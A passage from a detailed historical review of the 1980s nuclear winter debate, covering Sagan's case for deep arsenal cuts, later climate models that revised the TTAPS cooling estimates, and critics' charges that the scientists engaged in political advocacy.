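On extinction, though, the *Foreign Affairs* article was the more extreme of the two. Sagan quoted the biologists as saying that "almost any realistic case" of nuclear war between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction event at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Seitz says this passage never appeared in the published paper. If so, Sagan most likely quoted a draft that his co-authors or the journal's reviewers later softened. According to Seitz, strategists kept citing the stronger version. The TTAPS abstract went no further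 than "a serious threat to human survivors", but Smithsonian magazine joins it to the biologists' sentence about human extinction as though both came from the same paper.

### Keeping policy out of the conference

The organisers of the Washington conference wanted it to cover only science. Martin reports that its steering committee felt nuclear strategy and politics would "detract from the central scientific message".

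Questions from the audience made this difficult. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicide for the attacker and therefore its own deterrent. Sagan replied that this was "a policy area" he didn't want to discuss at length, but added that destroying all the major fixed targets would cross the threshold for nuclear winter. Nader thought the distinction was too fine and asked again. Sagan then said there was "an excellent chance" that a nation that made an effective first strike on another's weapons had "thereby committed suicide", even if the other nation never retaliated.

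Martin doubts that replacing the superpowers with "Nation A" and "Nation B" made this a scientific statement. He thinks the separation helped the scientists keep their authority, since they had no special standing as strategists. His point is sound, because the answer combined a climate calculation with a military estimate of how many warheads a first strike would need. Oddly, the rule also led Sagan to give his policy conclusion in one very confident sentence at the scientific conference, while in *Foreign Affairs*, where he had room for the numbers, he wrote only that a major first strike "may be an act of national suicide".

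### The argument for deep cuts

Sagan showed a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* article to a wide range of people, including the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and the physicist Edward Teller, and he answered many objections in advance. His argument runs as follows:

1. A climatic catastrophe becomes possible when somewhere between 500 and 2,000 strategic warheads explode.
2. The superpowers have about 18,000 of them, and nobody can guarantee that every future leader, institution and machine will prevent their use.
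3. A first strike large enough to disarm the other side would cross the threshold and destroy the attacker too, so a huge arsenal offers no usable advantage.
4. An arsenal below the threshold would still deter an attack.
5. Both sides should therefore cut their arsenals below the threshold, which means giving up more than 90 percent of their warheads.

A 90 percent cut would leave 1,800 warheads, near the top of Sagan's range for the threshold. He wrote that prudent policy would assume a threshold below the bottom of that range, which was 500 warheads. Getting under 500 would take a cut of more than 97 percent.

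Sagan judged proposals then before the public against this goal. Under the "build-down", each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones. At the pace he considered, the arsenals would not fall below the threshold until about 2020. He preferred "deep cuts", which would halve the arsenals by around 1995 and bring them below the threshold by 2000.

Sagan also estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. Assuming a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and another ten million years of humanity, he arrived at some 500 trillion. That is about a million times the death toll of a war that killed 500 million people. Unlike Schell's infinite stake, a finite figure can be compared with other losses. By this estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 500 million people. Applying the estimate to nuclear war still requires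 a probability of extinction, and neither Sagan nor the biologists offered one.

### Was there a threshold?

In a footnote, Sagan widened the range to between several hundred and a few thousand warheads. The light formula had given no reason to expect a sharp threshold, and Martin reports that later researchers discounted or qualified the idea.

The low end of the range depends a good deal on the 100 Mt scenario, which Sagan describes as burning the centres of 100 cities. Reaching his smoke threshold would require burning 30,000 square kilometres, or about 300 per city, roughly five times the area of Manhattan. *Reason* points out that TTAPS assumed twice as much fuel in this scenario as in the baseline war, which would halve the area needed. It also notes that the baseline had only about twice as many explosions over cities, which helps explain why the two wars looked almost equally bad.

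One version of Sagan's argument doesn't need a sharp threshold. He wrote that the further the arsenals were above the threshold, the more likely a major war was to cause the catastrophe. If the risk rises gradually, every cut reduces it, but 1,000 warheads is no longer a special number, and the argument no longer supports the claim that the worst "could not happen" below a certain level.

### Would a first strike destroy the attacker?

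Sagan counted about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles in the United States and about 1,400 in the Soviet Union. Each side also had bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. With two or three warheads for each target, a first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. He thought this was near the climatic threshold and perhaps well over it.

His own figures leave it uncertain whether a strike that raised only dust would reach his threshold of about 100 Tg. A typical warhead had a yield of 0.5 Mt, so the strike would total between 1,100 and 2,250 Mt. It would raise between 28 and 56 Tg of fine dust at the 25,000 tons per megaton he used for the 3,000 Mt attack on military targets, and between 165 and 338 Tg at the 150,000 tons per megaton of his "severe" cases. Larger warheads would also raise more dust.

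Fires could make up the difference, since many strategic targets, as Sagan noted, were close to forests or cities, especially in Europe and Asia. The attacker would also have to expect retaliation. If 10 percent of a 5,000-warhead arsenal survived and hit cities, those 500 warheads might be enough to cause nuclear winter. Sagan was right that a first strike had become more dangerous for the attacker, but the claim that it would be suicidal even without retaliation depended on fires, large warheads or adverse assumptions about dust.

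### Changing the targets and the weapons

Several critics accepted the danger but drew a different conclusion from it. If burning cities cause nuclear winter, they said, the superpowers could aim at other targets. *Reason* argued that American planners would continue to shift from cities to military targets, and that the Soviets were believed to have done so already. It also argued that a nuclear freeze would be the worst response, because it would preserve the older Soviet weapons most likely to cause severe climatic effects.

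Sagan answered that military targets and cities are often in the same place. American and Soviet doctrine also called for attacks on industry that supported the war, most of which was in or near cities. He discussed a treaty banning attacks on cities but did not see how anyone could verify it. Even if inspectors checked the coordinates in a missile, its owner could change them an hour later. He conceded that a symbolic treaty might have some merit.

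Smaller warheads were a harder problem for Sagan's argument. He expected missiles to become accurate to within about 35 metres, and engineers were developing warheads that would burrow into the ground before exploding. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres down digs a crater about 60 metres across, so a small, accurate warhead could destroy a missile silo while starting few fires. Sagan conceded that even several thousand of these explosions might not cause nuclear winter.

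Sagan objected that burrowing warheads, which could destroy silos without harming the climate, would be ideal for a first strike, so building them would frighten the other side. The change would also take years, during which both sides would have enough new weapons to be threatening and enough old ones to cause nuclear winter. He thought burrowing warheads might be acceptable once the older arsenals had fallen below the threshold for nuclear winter. These are good objections, but they concern how governments behave in a crisis, and the climate calculations alone supported either disarmament or a different kind of weapon.

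The argument over missile defence depends on whether the threshold is sharp. Sagan cited optimistic estimates that 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles would get through. Of 18,000 warheads, that is 900 to 5,400, enough to reach his threshold. *Reason* replied that even an imperfect defence could greatly reduce the climatic effects. This objection has merit if those effects increase gradually with the number of explosions and the other side doesn't build more missiles to compensate. Sagan expected the other side to build more.

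### Did a worse outcome strengthen deterrence?

Sagan believed that leaders who understood nuclear winter would be less likely to order a first strike. A defender of the existing arsenals could agree and conclude that the weapons were now even better at preventing war. Martin says this position assumes that leaders would go on relying on nuclear weapons to keep the peace, as they had in Europe since 1945. Sagan answered that fear restrains only people making a deliberate choice and does not prevent computer failures, unauthorised launches or "madness in high office". The disagreement is therefore about how much of the danger lies in deliberate decisions and how much in accidents, and atmospheric scientists have no special knowledge of that.

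Fear of nuclear winter might not restrain a leader in a crisis either. Nautilus Institute's *Implications of the "Nuclear Winter" Thesis* quotes a report, released under the US Freedom of Information Act, which concluded that the United States would probably still try to limit immediate damage to its own territory, even if nuclear winter might eventually cover the planet. A president who believes that missiles are about to arrive may try to destroy the enemy missiles still in their silos, despite the risk to later harvests.

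Seitz feared that the nuclear winter theory would weaken deterrence. NATO relied on its threat to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, where the Soviet Union had stronger forces. If Soviet leaders believed that NATO's own scientists had made carrying out this threat unthinkable, they might stop taking it seriously. Sagan agreed that threats nobody believes undermine deterrence, but he suggested that the only credible arsenal might now be one below the threshold for nuclear winter.

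Sagan acknowledged that with smaller arsenals, and so fewer targets, an attacker could destroy nearly all the other side's silos without crossing the threshold. He proposed keeping some weapons where an attacker could not reach them, such as on submarines, and putting only one warhead on each missile. If both sides have 500 single-warhead missiles and each silo takes two warheads to destroy, the attacker can destroy only 250 silos before running out.

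Sagan's answer on targets was weaker. He wrote that about a thousand warheads was of the same order as the arsenals that governments in the 1950s and 1960s had called an unmistakable deterrent, and that considerably fewer would probably be enough. But the 100 Mt scenario in TTAPS also has a thousand warheads exploding over cities. Sagan wanted limits on yield as the arsenals approached the threshold, so that fewer cities would burn if war came, but a force that small deters mainly by threatening cities.

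## How later models revised the projections, 1983 to 1990

Sagan's case for deep cuts relied on a model with no winds, seasons or coastlines. Two other groups had tried models that included some of these and presented their results at a seminar in Erice, Sicily, in August 1983, four months before *Science* published the TTAPS paper.

### Why the first results agreed

Michael MacCracken worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. His model averaged the atmosphere around each circle of latitude, so heat and smoke could move up, down, north and south, but it left out differences between east and west. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, used a three-dimensional model adapted from an older American one. Such a model, called a general circulation model, divides the air into boxes and repeatedly calculates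 how the wind, temperature and moisture in each box affect its neighbours.

*An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), a review for the US Air Force, compared the results of three studies. In the middle of a continent, the ground cooled by 30 to 60°C in the Livermore study, 20 to 40°C in the Soviet one and 30 to 40°C in TTAPS. Muench and colleagues thought these results were mostly not independent confirmation, because the three groups had used identical or similar estimates of how much soot the fires would make and how strongly it would absorb light. All three had also skipped the first few days, when separate plumes would still be rising and merging, and started with smoke already spread over hundreds of kilometres.

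All three groups also assumed a great deal of smoke, with optical depths above 3 for up to two weeks. Richard Lindzen, a Harvard meteorologist, pointed out at one of Aleksandrov's seminars that it made no difference whether the depth was 3 or 30, because almost no sunlight would reach the ground either way. The groups' agreement was therefore good evidence that near-darkness would make land very cold, but it did little to show that a war would produce that much smoke.

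The groups disagreed more about how long the cold would last. TTAPS let rain remove the smoke at the normal rate. MacCracken reasoned that warm smoky air above cold ground would suppress rain, so he slowed the removal in his model, and the temperature took about twice as long to recover. He also expected a summer war to bring dark, nearly wintry conditions to the middle latitudes, and a winter war to make the winter somewhat more severe.

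### The National Research Council's report

In early 1983 the Defense Department asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, to assess the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. The committee's 18 members included Birks, Toon, Turco and two retired vice admirals. It released its findings in December 1984, and the Council published them in 1985 as *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*.

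The committee's baseline war used 6,500 Mt, about half the world's arsenal. Of this, 1,500 Mt exploded at ground level and another 1,500 Mt struck targets in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas. The committee assumed that three-quarters of the combustible material in the affected parts of cities would burn, that 4 percent of it would become smoke, and that rain in the fire plumes would immediately remove half of that smoke. The limited data on smoke production were consistent with anything from 1 to 6 percent, a range that would cut the urban smoke to a quarter of the baseline or raise it by half.

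By then Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), had published the first American three-dimensional runs. These simulations held the smoke in place instead of letting the wind move it. Drawing on recent three-dimensional work, the committee wrote that a summer war might cool the land in the northern temperate zone by an average of 10 to 25°C, with much less cooling along the coasts. A winter war might change temperatures there very little, although places further south would cool significantly.

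The committee declined to name a most probable temperature change. Some reviewers of the draft wanted it to conclude that nobody could yet calculate the effects at all. The committee refused, partly because readers might mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation of nuclear winter. It concluded that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects, which is weaker than the TTAPS statement that serious effects were the most probable outcome.

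Some specialists thought even the NAS report was a little too confident. In *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a memo that circulated the report's summary at Livermore, Knox (1984) was relieved that the report was as good as it was. But Knox thought it had played down the uncertainty about how much smoke forest and urban fires would produce, which might be larger than the uncertainty about how rain would remove the smoke.

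### What made the cooling milder

In a three-dimensional model, wind carries heat from the sea onto the land. This makes a large difference near coasts, but little difference in the first few days in the middle of Asia or North America. Crutzen and two colleagues showed how much the choice of model mattered. In 1984 they revised the fuel estimates and calculated 140 Tg of smoke, including 51 Tg of soot. Using a single-column model with no ocean, they found that a continental interior would cool by about 40°C in spring or autumn, similar to the TTAPS result.

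Smoke has less effect in winter, when there is little sunlight to block, and later three-dimensional runs gave a winter cooling of only a few degrees. A spring war cooled the land almost as much as a summer war and was more likely to cause frost, because the land started out colder.

If smoke with an optical depth of 2 covers a region evenly, about 14 percent of the direct sunlight gets through. If the same smoke gathers so that half the region has a depth of 3 and the other half a depth of 1, about 5 percent gets through in the first half and 37 percent in the second, for an average of 21 percent. Patchy smoke therefore cools the region less on average than even smoke, although the ground under the thick patches gets colder.

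Rain in the normal atmosphere removes about 60 percent of the soot in the lowest kilometre of air each day, but only about 8 percent of the soot at 10 km. At those rates, half the soot near the ground is gone in less than a day, but removing half the soot at 10 km takes more than eight days.

TTAPS had assumed that rain would remove 25 to 50 percent of the smoke from the fire plumes before it could spread. Muench and colleagues ran five simulations of the storm clouds that would form above burning cities, and in most of them rain removed less than 5 percent. Turco and colleagues described a possible reason in their 1990 update of the TTAPS work. Cloud droplets need particles to form on, and in one set of laboratory tests they formed on 25 to 75 percent of wood-smoke particles but only about 1 percent of kerosene soot particles. If rain removes 5 percent of the smoke instead of 50, almost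 twice as much survives. Prompt rain was therefore a weak reason to expect a milder outcome, though ordinary weather systems might still remove a good deal of smoke in the following days.

### Smoke that lifts itself

In 1983, Sagan had no figures for how long sun-heated smoke would stay aloft. Robert Malone and colleagues, including Toon, set out to calculate this at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. They modified NCAR's three-dimensional model so that wind carried the smoke, rain removed it and sunlight heated it, and they ran the model for both July and January.

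Soot warms the air around it, which expands and rises, carrying the soot above the layer where most rain forms. The temperature inversion beneath the soot also suppresses storms that might otherwise reach it. Dust storms on Mars were already a known example of particles heating the air and spreading around a planet.

Turco and colleagues summarised July simulations of this kind from several groups. In these simulations, between 25 and 40 percent of the smoke escapes removal by rain if it starts low, and up to 60 percent if it starts higher. The surviving smoke covers the Northern Hemisphere and most of the Southern within three weeks and stays in the atmosphere for about a year. The wind that carries warmth inland and makes the early cooling milder therefore also carries smoke to countries that the 1983 single-column model could not represent.

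This process needs strong sunlight, so a July war would cause both the deepest cooling and the most persistent smoke. After a January war, more of the smoke would probably wash out before the growing season.

Rising smoke also revived concern about ozone, which had faded when the superpowers moved to smaller warheads. In two preliminary studies from 1988, the heated smoke rose into the northern stratosphere and pushed much of the ozone layer towards the Southern Hemisphere. Nitric oxide from the explosions, mixed with the smoke, destroyed part of what was left. After 20 days the Northern Hemisphere had lost 40 to 50 percent of its ozone, about half through displacement and half through chemical reactions.

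Snow, ice and the ocean could prolong the cold. Snow and sea ice reflect sunlight, so if they spread during the first year, the ground absorbs less heat even after the smoke thins. In some simulations the sea surface cooled by 2 to 6°C, which could bring significant cooling in the second summer. Soot that settles on snow works against the cooling by darkening the snow, which then absorbs more sunlight. Turco and colleagues called the models' treatment of the ocean crude, and this is the least certain part of the projections.

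### The international assessment of 1985

The largest review of the decade came from SCOPE, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, which belonged to the International Council of Scientific Unions. SCOPE's *Executive Summary* says the review deliberately sought a "middle ground" between minimum and worst-case assumptions. In 1983, Ehrlich and colleagues had instead taken the most severe war as their reference case.

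SCOPE considered a war of about 6,000 Mt and more than 12,000 warheads, but stressed that the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres mattered more than any other assumption about the war. After rain had removed 30 to 50 percent of the smoke, between 50 and 150 Tg would remain, containing about 30 Tg of soot. One can convert this into an optical depth. If each gram of soot absorbs 7 square metres' worth of light and the soot spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, then

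absorption optical depth = (30 × 10¹² g × 7 m²/g) ÷ (2.55 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 0.8

This measure counts only the light that soot absorbs, not the light that smoke scatters. By this measure, the TTAPS and National Research Council baselines were both about 1.4.

Under dense patches of smoke, SCOPE expected land to cool by 20 to 40°C within days. Over a larger area, average summer temperatures in the northern middle latitudes could drop to "levels typical of fall or early winter" for weeks or more, and most rain from summer storms would stop. After a war in winter, the weather in many places might be hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary severe winter. SCOPE expected the Southern Hemisphere to cool by no more than several degrees at first, but thought worse outcomes were possible with more smoke.

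SCOPE also reconsidered forest fires, the subject of Crutzen and Birks's original calculation. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, reports that a new study of rural targets had found 10 to 100 times less fuel than previously estimated. A later analysis raised that study's figures by a factor of about 10. Under either set of figures, forests had become a secondary source of smoke, and the outcome depended mainly on what burned in cities and at oil depots.

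### From nuclear winter to nuclear autumn

Thompson and Schneider's *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) presented newer NCAR results in *Foreign Affairs*, which had published Sagan's argument for deep cuts. Both scientists had worked on the 1984 runs, so they were revising their own projections as well as those of TTAPS.

In "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider rejected the two claims that mattered most for Sagan's policy argument. They saw no real potential for human extinction and no plausible threshold at which severe effects would suddenly begin. They considered the probability of the original global apocalypse vanishingly small.

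Thompson and Schneider still held that a large war could seriously disrupt the climate, and they expected that disruption to threaten people far from the fighting. They thought conditions would be closer to autumn than to winter over much of the affected area, which gave rise to the name "nuclear autumn". They objected when people took the name to mean that the effects would be harmless, as some political commentators soon did. Autumn weather normally does little damage because farmers have already harvested most of their crops, but it can destroy a harvest if it comes in July.

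Their result also depended on how high the smoke started. They spread it from the ground up to 7 km, with half of it below 2.8 km. This was the lowest starting height among the main studies, and later simulations of city fires put the midpoint between 4 and 6 km. Low smoke washes out sooner, so this choice probably shortened the effects they calculated, but their objection to a sharp threshold does not depend on it.

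Turco argued in the same year that nothing much had changed. He wrote that the newer three-dimensional results were very similar to those of 1983 if one allowed for ocean heat and for the season. This is correct about the size of the temperature *drop*, as a rough comparison shows:

| | TTAPS, 1983 | Three-dimensional July runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal land temperature | 13°C (yearly average) | 25°C |
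| Cooling before allowing for oceans | 28 to 38°C | Not applicable |
| Cooling with oceans | 14 to 19°C, if one halves the figure | 13°C in the central case |
| Resulting temperature | −15 to −25°C, as published | 12°C |

In their 1990 update, Turco and colleagues halved the cooling in single-column models to allow for the oceans, a larger reduction than the 30 percent Sagan had suggested in 1983. With this correction, the old and new temperature drops are close. But readers of the 1983 abstract had seen a prediction of −15 to −25°C on land, and the central July case now averaged about 12°C. Turco could reasonably say that the physics had held up, though a critic could fairly reply that the prediction most people remembered was wrong.

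### The TTAPS update of 1990

In January 1990 the original five scientists published a new smoke estimate in *Science*. They started with an inventory of flammable materials instead of the area of burning cities, which they had used before. They assumed that roughly half the urban stocks in the warring countries would burn, and estimated the soot from each type of fuel.

| Fuel | Amount burned (Tg) | Share that becomes soot | Soot (Tg) |
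|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and lumber | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Petroleum products | 600 | 6% | 36 |
| Plastics | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Asphalt roofing | 125 | 10% | 12.5 |
| Vegetation | 150 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Total | 5,075 | 2.1% on average | 105 |

Wood makes up almost four-fifths of this fuel but supplies less than two-fifths of the soot. Most of the rest comes from oil, plastics and asphalt. Turco and colleagues assumed that rain would promptly remove 20 percent of the soot, which leaves 84 Tg of soot and an absorption optical depth of 2.3.

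Turco and colleagues acknowledged large errors in the 1983 inputs. They had overestimated the fuel by a factor of two or three and the prompt removal of smoke by rain by about two, and had underestimated the share of fuel that becomes soot by about five. (The average share in the table is four times the 1983 figure of 0.5 percent.) Because the errors worked in opposite directions, they could say that the predicted effects had changed by no more than a factor of two.

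If several inputs were wrong by factors of two to five, the 1983 total was close to the later one partly by luck. The later estimate also remained very uncertain. With every input set to its least or most favourable value, the optical depth ranges from 0.24 to 10.4. At the low end the hemisphere loses about 35 percent of its sunlight, and at the high end it is effectively dark. Joyce Penner of Livermore had made the same criticism of the whole field in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), arguing that published values for the smoke allowed one to predict either comparatively minor effects on climate or massive ones.

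Scientists had better evidence that smoke causes cooling. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 1982 lowered average daytime temperatures in the north-central United States by 1.5 to 4°C. In September 1987, smoke from fires in Oregon and California covered the Klamath River valley for three weeks, and daytime temperatures there were at times 20°C below normal. Night-time minimums hardly changed in either case, as expected if lost sunlight caused the cooling. Forest smoke absorbs less light than soot from cities, so these fires support the basic mechanism but do not show how cold a continent would get.

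The main estimates from the period use different wars, seasons and measures of temperature, so the rows below do not form a simple downward trend:

| Study | Model and season | War or smoke | Cooling over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | Single column, yearly average | 5,000 Mt; absorption optical depth 1.4 | 28 to 38°C, without ocean heat |
| Livermore, 1983 | Two-dimensional | Total optical depth above 3, including scattering | 30 to 60°C in continental interiors |
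| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1983 | Three-dimensional | Total optical depth above 3, including scattering | 20 to 40°C in continental interiors |
| National Research Council, 1984 | Three-dimensional, summer | 6,500 Mt; absorption optical depth 1.4 | Average of 10 to 25°C |
| SCOPE, 1985 | Several types, summer | 6,000 Mt; absorption optical depth about 0.8 | 20 to 40°C under dense patches; average summer temperatures like autumn or early winter |
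| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Three-dimensional, summer | Smoke mixed up to 7 km | Summer temperatures like autumn |
| Turco and colleagues, 1990 | Three-dimensional, summer | About half of urban fuel burns; absorption optical depth 2 to 3 | Average of 10 to 20°C; up to 35°C locally |

The latest July simulations that Turco and colleagues reviewed allow a cleaner comparison because they varied only the smoke. Land between 30 and 70 degrees north cooled over a five-day period by an average of about 5°C at an absorption optical depth of 0.3, 13°C at 1 and 22°C at 3. The cooling increased steadily across this range, with no sign of a threshold. Turco and colleagues still maintained that 100 Mt aimed at cities could produce an optical depth of about 1.

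### Extinction, deep cold and famine

Of the 1983 projections, the possibility of human extinction had lost the most support. Extinction would have required lethal conditions in the Southern Hemisphere, where the newer models showed the smallest changes. Simulations for Australia gave a cooling of 2 to 4°C on land, 20 to 30 percent less summer sunlight and about half the normal rain. Those changes would badly damage farming, but people already live through larger differences between seasons. The 1990 update warns of effects that could threaten most of the human population but does not mention human extinction. Nobody had proved extinction impossible, but neither Ehrlich and colleagues in 1983 nor the later modellers had explained how everyone would die.

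Later models made months of deep frost across whole continents look much less likely, but in most of the baseline simulations temperatures still fell below freezing in some places in midsummer. Continental interiors could cool by 30 to 35°C for at least a day when the smoke's optical depth was 1 or more, and frost could occur throughout the middle latitudes in the first month. The models differed on how far the freezing would extend and how long it would last. Extensive freezing spread south to the subtropics only with the larger amounts of smoke.

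The newer models strengthened the prediction of famine. Sagan had cited an estimate that a cooling of 12 to 15°C would eliminate American wheat and corn, and the central July case now fell within that range. The newer models also calculated rainfall, which the single-column model could not usefully do. Over northern mid-latitude land, July rainfall dropped by about 75 percent whether the optical depth was 0.3 or 3. Most simulations also predicted that the Asian summer monsoon would fail. Hundreds of millions of people in countries that might have no part in the war depended on it for food.

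The famine claim survived revisions that weakened the other two claims because a harvest can fail without a frost. The number of deaths would still depend on grain stocks, trade and the date of the war, none of which a climate model can predict. SCOPE's second volume dealt with agriculture, and a panel for the White House science office reviewed its findings in 1988. According to Turco and colleagues, the panel concluded that SCOPE had in all likelihood underestimated the damage.

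## Charges of political advocacy and the scientists' replies, 1984 to 1988

While modellers were revising the nuclear winter forecasts, critics accused the scientists who had made them of seeking publicity before publication, avoiding peer review, hiding uncertainty and choosing conclusions that supported disarmament.

Some of these critics wanted fewer nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group. Others defended the American build-up. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pushed for the hydrogen bomb, and the astronomer Robert Jastrow both supported Reagan's missile defence. Russell Seitz, who wrote the fiercest attack, wanted the United States to keep its military strength against the Soviet Union.

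Several participants had also taken part in earlier environmental disputes. Martin notes that John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had long criticised prophecies of environmental doom, and that the physicist S. Fred Singer had made calculations that undercut warnings about supersonic airliners and ozone. On the other side, Paul Ehrlich had been warning of ecological disaster since *The Population Bomb*. Martin found that nearly all of them kept their old assumptions about how fragile nature is. That is a good reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't show who was right.

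### Publicity and peer review

*Reason* magazine's 1985 critique objected that the publicity campaign had come before the scientific paper. *Reason* said most scientists would find this more consistent with "stock-market manipulation or disguised political purposes" than with honest inquiry. (The same article called the TTAPS study a "brilliant tour-de-force".)

The charge carried more weight coming from Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT who took no position on arms policy in his article. Emanuel (1986), in *Towards a scientific exercise*, a commentary in *Nature*, wrote that nuclear winter research had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He gave three reasons:

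- Researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke.
- The global models were highly approximate.
- The results had appeared in popular literature before peer review.

None of the reasons Emanuel gave for the charge of "lack of scientific integrity" involved falsified results, although the phrase suggests fraud. He was also introducing a paper he liked, in which Golding and colleagues simulated the first day of a smoke plume. They found that sun-heated air could rise at 20 centimetres per second, or about 700 metres an hour. Water vapour would then condense, and rain might remove much of the smoke before it spread. Emanuel welcomed the paper as a step away from "political advocacy" and towards science, so he evidently thought the field could recover.

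Emanuel's charge reached a newspaper within three weeks, when a column in the *Christian Science Monitor* on 11 February 1986 called nuclear winter more propaganda than science for now. A correspondent replied in the newspaper's *Scientists on nuclear winter*, quoting a complaint from the column that matches Emanuel's third reason almost word for word and that the columnist had presumably taken from *Nature*. The correspondent answered that scientists had reviewed the SCOPE report extensively at a 1985 workshop at the University of Essex, and that researchers from American weapons laboratories had taken part. The findings had therefore received serious review by the time the column appeared, though this does not excuse the order of events in 1983.

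Seitz claimed that TTAPS had avoided ordinary peer review altogether. In the newspaper article that *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* reprints, he says Sagan took the results to a chosen few at a closed meeting in April 1983, sent the participants questionnaires and published only his favourite two dozen comments. In reply, TTAPS defended their peer review and pointed to other groups that had confirmed their work.

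Taken literally, Seitz's claim is hard to reconcile with his own article. He says that the passage comparing nuclear war to the extinction of the dinosaurs "failed to pass peer review" at *Science*. If so, the journal's reviewers did their job by removing an extravagant claim from the biology paper. He had better grounds for complaining that the *Science* paper left out its supporting data, 136 pages by his count.

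### Hidden uncertainty

Maddox published two cautionary comments in *Nature* in early 1984. The title of the first, "From Santorini to armageddon", refers to a volcanic island. Some critics cited volcanoes to argue that a nuclear war would be no worse than a large eruption. The proponents correctly answered that soot absorbs far more sunlight than volcanic dust. Maddox's second comment, "Nuclear winter not yet established", ran in the same issue as the first American three-dimensional results. Its title describes a moderate position, compatible with the "clear possibility" that the National Research Council reported at the end of that year.

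Singer objected in a letter to *Science* in January 1985, and TTAPS replied in the same issue. According to bleu255's *1985 Science Letter On a "Nuclear Winter", S. Fred Singer*, he argued that rain and thunderstorms would soon clean the air. He also asked whether predicting a global holocaust made war less likely, and whether it was ethical to ignore less dramatic scenarios, such as bombs exploding in the air instead of at the ground. The ethical question was fair, since the TTAPS scenarios did cluster around severe outcomes, but explosions in the air were a poor example. They raise less dust, but over a city they start large fires, and the 100 Mt scenario already consisted entirely of such explosions.

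Teller also expected rain to remove the smoke. According to *Reason*, he argued that the atmosphere holds about 10,000 times as much water as the 225 million tons of smoke in the baseline war, and that this water recycles in about a week. But most of that water is near the ground, so the comparison is of little use for smoke that starts high up, which rain removes much more slowly.

*Reason* added that the baseline smoke was similar to what the world emits every year without catastrophe. That comparison leaves out how long smoke stays in the air. If ordinary smoke lasts a week, only about 4 million of the 225 million tons emitted annually are in the air at any time, but a war would release most of its smoke within days or weeks.

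Teller had doubts about nuclear winter but wrote that it had not been excluded. Ehrlich and colleagues had used nearly the same words about human extinction. Sagan had opened his *Foreign Affairs* article with a 1947 remark by Teller that a future atomic war might "endanger the survival of man". Teller and Sagan disagreed about how likely the disaster was and, more importantly, about what a government should do when nobody can rule out such a disaster.

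The charge that the scientists hid their uncertainty fits *Parade*, whose readers were told that scientists still disagreed only on "points of detail". In *Science*, however, TTAPS called their results "necessarily imprecise", and Sagan described the main limitations in *Foreign Affairs*. The uncertainty was large, as Penner's *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* later showed.

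The critics were also selective. Martin observes that they mostly listed weaknesses in other people's models instead of building their own. The weaknesses they listed, such as the treatment of gaps in the smoke and its removal by rain, all suggested a milder result. They rarely mentioned the uncertainty about whether heated smoke would rise into the stratosphere, which suggested a more severe one.

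### Conclusions chosen to suit disarmament

Seitz, as quoted by Martin, accused the scientists of politicising their work to the point of advertising "mere conjecture as hard fact". Martin agrees that the peace movement created the conditions for the research and argues that the 1983 papers pushed readers towards certain conclusions. But he adds that military needs had openly set the agenda for decades of weapons research, and few people rejected its findings for that reason.

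A political motive can explain why someone studies a question or reports the worst case, but it less easily explains why people without that motive get similar results. Scouras and colleagues list the Defense Nuclear Agency and the Department of Energy among the funders of the follow-up studies. The modellers at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, had no obvious interest in disarmament, yet they found that smoke could lift itself and last longer than TTAPS had assumed. Thompson and Schneider, who had helped produce the early results, later published milder ones, which would also not be easy to explain if politics had determined the answers.

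Some critics objected mainly to the policies linked to nuclear winter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic* (1985), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter did not really dispute that enough warheads on enough flammable targets might cause a deep freeze. He objected to the alliance between nuclear winter theorists and people who wanted to prevent war by threatening to annihilate civilians, which he found morally repugnant. The newspaper also asked why either superpower would attack Jakarta, Bombay and New Delhi, as a Swedish study assumed. Wohlstetter's objection would also apply to a forecast of milder cooling, or "nuclear autumn", because a small force aimed at cities threatens civilians however much temperatures fall.

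Rathjens is the best evidence that the scientists lost potential support because of how they presented their work. In a 1986 newspaper article, Seitz quotes him as calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". The article gives no source for the remark, and Martin's later check of Seitz's quotations does not cover it. But it fits what Rathjens told the *New York Times* in January 1990, when he dismissed the talk of widespread freezing as "hyperbole". He had put newer, lower smoke estimates into a standard model and found a summer cooling of about 9°C, compared with the range of 10 to 20°C that TTAPS had just published.

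Rathjens, an arms control advocate who distrusted the group, had calculated a midsummer cooling of 9°C, only one degree below the bottom of the group's range. A cooling that large is a serious threat to crops, and he could have used it to argue for arms control, but he objected to the talk of a freeze. He also doubted that the group had a robust basis for its conclusions.

### Seitz's article

In the autumn of 1986 Seitz published "In from the Cold: 'Nuclear Winter' Melts Down" in *The National Interest*, a conservative foreign policy journal. A shorter version in the *Wall Street Journal* reached a much larger audience. Seitz declared nuclear winter dead and blamed a "notorious lack of scientific integrity", quoting Emanuel.

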